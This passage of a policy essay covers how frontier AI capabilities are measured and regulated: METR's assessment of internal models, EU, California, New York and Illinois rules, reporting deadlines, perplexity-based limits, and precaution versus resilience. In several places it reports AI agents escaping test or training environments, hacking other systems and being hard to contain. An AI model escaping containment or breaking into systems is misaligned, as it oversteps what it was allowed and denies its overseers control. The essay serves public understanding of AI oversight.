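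The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested in September appears in the November assessment as "Model 3 Early". METR's observations came 47 days before the release. At the growth rate in METR's latest time-horizon update, the length of tasks models can complete would grow by about a third in that time. This is only a rough guide to the public's delay in getting access, because employees may have had the model before METR did, and Anthropic may have kept improving it until release.

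Leaving out unreleased models can also hide a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the usual rate of progress before and after, but that adding the internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR dated each model in its assessment by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

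Internal deployment also removes a source of evidence that outsiders normally have. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it was somewhat reassured by the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. People outside the company can't make such reports about a model used only internally.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models would be safe to release, and some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. These accounts describe what employees think, and outsiders have no published test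 results to check them against.

#### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

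Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The warning was public, but outsiders learned that AI models were involved only when the companies said so. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the US.

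An outside body might be able to check such a discovery without learning the method. If the weakness lets someone recover secret keys, the outsider could create a new pair of keys, give the company only the public key and ask for the secret key, which would be easy to check. But this works only if the attack is practical on keys of some useful size, and it would confirm only an ability that the company had already chosen to reveal.

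### Reasons for secrecy and ways to inform the public

In the cryptography case, publishing the methods could help attackers before people have replaced the vulnerable systems. By contrast, Anthropic said the redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is already speeding up research, describing how one company achieved this could help its rivals do the same. That would harm Anthropic commercially, and could also speed up the whole industry.

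This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic decides what to redact and also benefits commercially from secrecy. A British parliamentary committee asked the company about the redactions in November. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz accepts the public redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks the US Congress should demand the full version.

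METR's own rules also limit who can check its work. Only the researchers directly involved can see information about non-public models, which they refer to by code names (METR, 2026). These rules help make companies willing to share their data, but they meant even a colleague such as Cotra had to rely on the public version.

METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. Some of its practices already go in that direction. It reserves the right to say when a company has redacted something important, and in the November assessment it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. After the February risk report, it recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, and asked Anthropic to publish other measures that might give earlier warning of progress.

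METR has also tried assessing companies over a fixed period instead of waiting for a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. An assessment on a fixed schedule can cover a model that a developer never intends to release, provided the developer tells the assessors it exists.

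## Laws and proposed limits for new models

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A government can demand such evidence by law, but it still needs some way to recognise a dangerous new ability. Existing rules use training compute, test results, comparison with earlier models, incident reports and outside audits.

Training compute is the simplest threshold to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither figure measures what a model can do, and better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. A METR employee, speaking personally, thinks such efficiency gains are a large part of the recent speed-up in AI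 research (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Compute therefore works best for deciding which developers the rules apply to.

### When the EU accepts a comparison with an earlier model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the EU's detailed rules. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act.

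A company that signs has to assess each new model fully before putting it on the EU market, and independent outside evaluators have to take part. The company can skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk, such as help with cyberattacks, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the *safe reference model*. (It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found none who were qualified.)

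An earlier model can serve as the reference if:

- it went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or the developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent the report to the EU's AI Office
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a developer's own models
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable

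The new model then counts as similarly safe if:

- the developer has looked for new ways the model could cause this kind of harm and foresees none that differ materially
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk
- the developer knows of no difference between the models that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher

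The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Under the exemption, the developer can skip the outside evaluation and doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model after release to study that risk. If the model counts as similarly safe for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update to its report. The developer still has to run its own tests.

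Most frontier models shouldn't qualify, because they score higher than their predecessors on almost every benchmark. The provision is more useful for smaller or cheaper models. The danger is that a model could qualify despite having improved in a way the benchmarks don't measure.

#### How a new ability could get through

Suppose a developer wants to release a cheap coding model and compares it with an older model that has passed the full assessment. The developer uses two hacking tests, one made up of short exercises and the other an attack on a hardened company network. Neither tests whether the model can break into a small office network, a task of medium difficulty.

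On the logistic scale used for AISI's network, let the older model have an ability of 4 and the new one 6. The three jobs have difficulties of 0, 5 and 14:

| Job | In the tests? | Older model succeeds | New model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercise | yes | 98% | 99.8% |
| Small office network | no | 27% | 73% |
| Hardened network | yes | 0.005% | 0.03% |

On 100 short exercises, the models would typically score 98 and 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Both would almost certainly fail every attempt on the hardened network. The benchmarks would show no clear difference between the models, even though the new one is nearly three times as likely to get into the office network.

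The exemption now depends on what else the developer knows. If the developer trained the new model on hacking, it knows of a relevant difference and can't use the exemption. But if the model got better at hacking by learning to find bugs in ordinary software, the developer might not foresee the danger and could skip the outside evaluation, which had the best chance of finding the ability.

A strict reading of the Code would prevent this. The Code requires tests that bring out as much ability as a relevant attacker could, and a test on which both models score close to 0% or 100% is hardly state of the art. But the developer first decides whether its own tests meet that standard, then has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. The Office may receive the report only on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version first. A shared score of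 zero is especially weak evidence, since models went straight from never solving AISI's hardest network to solving it every time.

The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in capability could add up over a series of models until the final one is far more capable than the first. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the newer model can stay on the market in the meantime.

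Whether a developer has to protect a model from theft depends on a similar comparison. The Code's security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download. If tests miss an important ability, the developer could leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

#### What outside evaluators get

When the exemption doesn't apply, the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, along with access to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. By comparison, METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research had three days for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office also receives the developer's full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

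### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore test a model even if its developer considers an old comparison good enough. However, it needs a reason to begin an evaluation, and it faces the same measurement problems as everyone else.

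So far, that reason has come from incidents. Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

A gap in the law may limit the investigations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Code asks companies to manage risks during development too, but it is a way of complying with the Act and can't extend it. If the lawyers are right, the EU has the least power over models that nobody outside the company can use.

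### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of models. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks that also covers how they use models internally and secure unreleased ones. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or, as Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, on another reasonable schedule they choose.

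The public doesn't see these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, one change to the bill removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. State officials can learn about a powerful internal model months before anyone else, but they have to judge the developer's own summary without help from outside experts who have read the same evidence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

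Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor who can read internal records might find problems that no benchmark shows, although METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the auditor's access will matter more than how often audits happen.

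The penalties are small by European standards. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

### Reporting deadlines and the pace of releases

METR's November update put the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete at about 110 days. At that rate, models would improve by this much in the time each rule allows:

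| Requirement | Time allowed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| New York: report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 2% |
| EU Code: first report of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 3% |
| California: report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 10% |
| California: usual interval between summaries on internal use | 3 months | 77% |
| EU Code: update the report on a leading model | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
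| California: review the safety framework | 1 year | 10-fold |
| Illinois: independent audit, from 2028 | 1 year | 10-fold |

The incident deadlines are short enough to keep up with new models, but developers report incidents only after something has gone wrong. In the EU, the deadline also runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that Claude had broken into a real system in January, so even a report filed within five days of the discovery would have come seven months after the break-in.

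The longer intervals span several generations of models. Epoch AI lists four models that successively set the record on its capabilities index between September 2024 and April 2025, on average 72 days apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The EU requires an update every six months, but a model may no longer be among its developer's best by the time the update is due, and the requirement then lapses.

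This matters less for released models than the table suggests, because the EU Code and California's law also require a report for each new frontier model around the time of release. A model used only inside the company has no release to trigger a report. For such a model, the EU Code calls for lighter tests at points the developer chooses, such as after a certain amount of training, while under California's law the developer reports in the next summary. A developer could train a model, use it to help build its successor and retire it within one quarterly reporting period.

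### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

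Their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model reads four tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model might give 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of 2.8. Perfect prediction would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the *loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the second.

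Measuring perplexity needs no judge because the text contains the answers. A simple program can calculate it from the probability the model gives each token, even if the model is far weaker or stronger than any before it. Perplexity also largely avoids floor and ceiling effects, because a weak model still gives every token some probability, and a strong one can keep improving until only the text's inherent unpredictability is left.

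The text has to be new to the model, since a model that has memorised a file will predict it almost perfectly. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published figures come from computer code kept out of training. OpenAI acknowledges that this set of code is small.

A perplexity score doesn't show which abilities a model has. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Anyone setting a limit would be guessing how dangerous the models just below it are. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but testing that involves all the same difficulties as using AI monitors.

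#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index:

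| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Don't Worry About the Vase also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have done little to restrain OpenAI while it developed its first reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure is now more informative.

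Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a developer could raise a model's loss with almost no effort and without making the model weaker. For example, a model that gives the right next token a probability of 80% each time has a perplexity of 1.25. If the developer flattened its probabilities so that the right token got 60%, perplexity would rise to 1.67. The right token would still come first, so a model that always picks the most likely token would write exactly the same text.

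Unlike a leaderboard, a limit would thus give a developer a reason to want a bad score. An inspector with access to the model could detect a trick this crude, which is another reason the proposal needs someone to check compliance. The figures also can't be compared directly between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Anthropic's commercial interests could also influence which measures it prefers, but this argument doesn't depend on those interests.

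#### How much would a limit slow things down?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their perplexity stays the same. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the frontier for such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could slow progress by about half at most. At Epoch's 14 points a year, the four-point step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would then take nearly seven months instead of a little over three.

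Ivanov is not sure the result carries over, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the real slowdown might be smaller. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how a company divides its compute, and describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. These measures are closer than loss to what people worry about, but they are harder to make. METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, even with far more access than most assessors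 get.

Another option is to restrict the compute that companies use to make models more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of this work that deliberately errs towards counting too much. A compute limit doesn't require testing the finished model, but someone has to decide whether an experiment counts as safety research or as ordinary development, and companies would have good reason to describe their work as safety research.

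Perplexity could reasonably be used as a warning sign. An unexpected fall would show that a new model may differ from its predecessors and needs new tests, while a steady value would prove little. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures as a natural basis for limits in many possible schemes, and a measure can serve that purpose without capturing everything a model can do.

### The case for precaution

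All these rules have to deal with models that pass tests that may have been unable to detect the danger. Suppose one in ten new models has a certain dangerous ability. If a test finds the ability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to about 1%. If the test finds it only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the risk only to 9.5%.

Whether to release the model then depends on how much harm a bad release would do compared with a delay. If it would do 20 times as much, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk of a bad release is above 5%. The developer should therefore release the model after the good test and hold it back after the bad one, even though neither test found a problem.

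Samwald and colleagues build some of this reasoning into the EU Code, which invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. The Code calls for companies to consider current trends when they identify risks. Their safety margins must also account for the fact that a test may have failed to show a model's full ability. Companies can take precautions and still release a model. The Code's examples include giving access to vetted users first and widening it gradually.

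The main difficulty is the one-in-ten figure, which I chose for the example and which nobody knows for a real new model.

People who expect danger and people who don't will start from different estimates of the risk, and an uninformative test can't bring those estimates closer together. Applied strictly, the argument would also stop every model, since no test rules out every danger. A company that waits alone may also fall behind a less careful one. OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared rules. It says that pausing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

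### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on preparing society than on predicting what models will do. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the models are, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Resilience avoids much of the measurement problem. A company that installs security updates and has people ready to respond to a break-in is safer whichever model the attacker uses, even one that its developer never tested or that anyone can download. A capability threshold protects people only if the developer notices that a model has crossed it. Thresholds are also hard to set because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps.

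But defenders still need some idea of what to prepare for, and evaluations are one of the few ways to find out. The breach of AISI's hardened network shows that measures which stopped one model can fail against the next within months. The network lacked recent updates and had no one defending it, though, so the breach doesn't show that defence is hopeless. Resilience also offers less protection against a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, or against harms that people can't repair afterwards.

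The largest constraint is the time it takes to replace vulnerable systems. After finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027. Many organisations with fewer specialists will probably need longer. Holding back the models or methods that can exploit these systems gives people time to replace them, which is the lasting solution.
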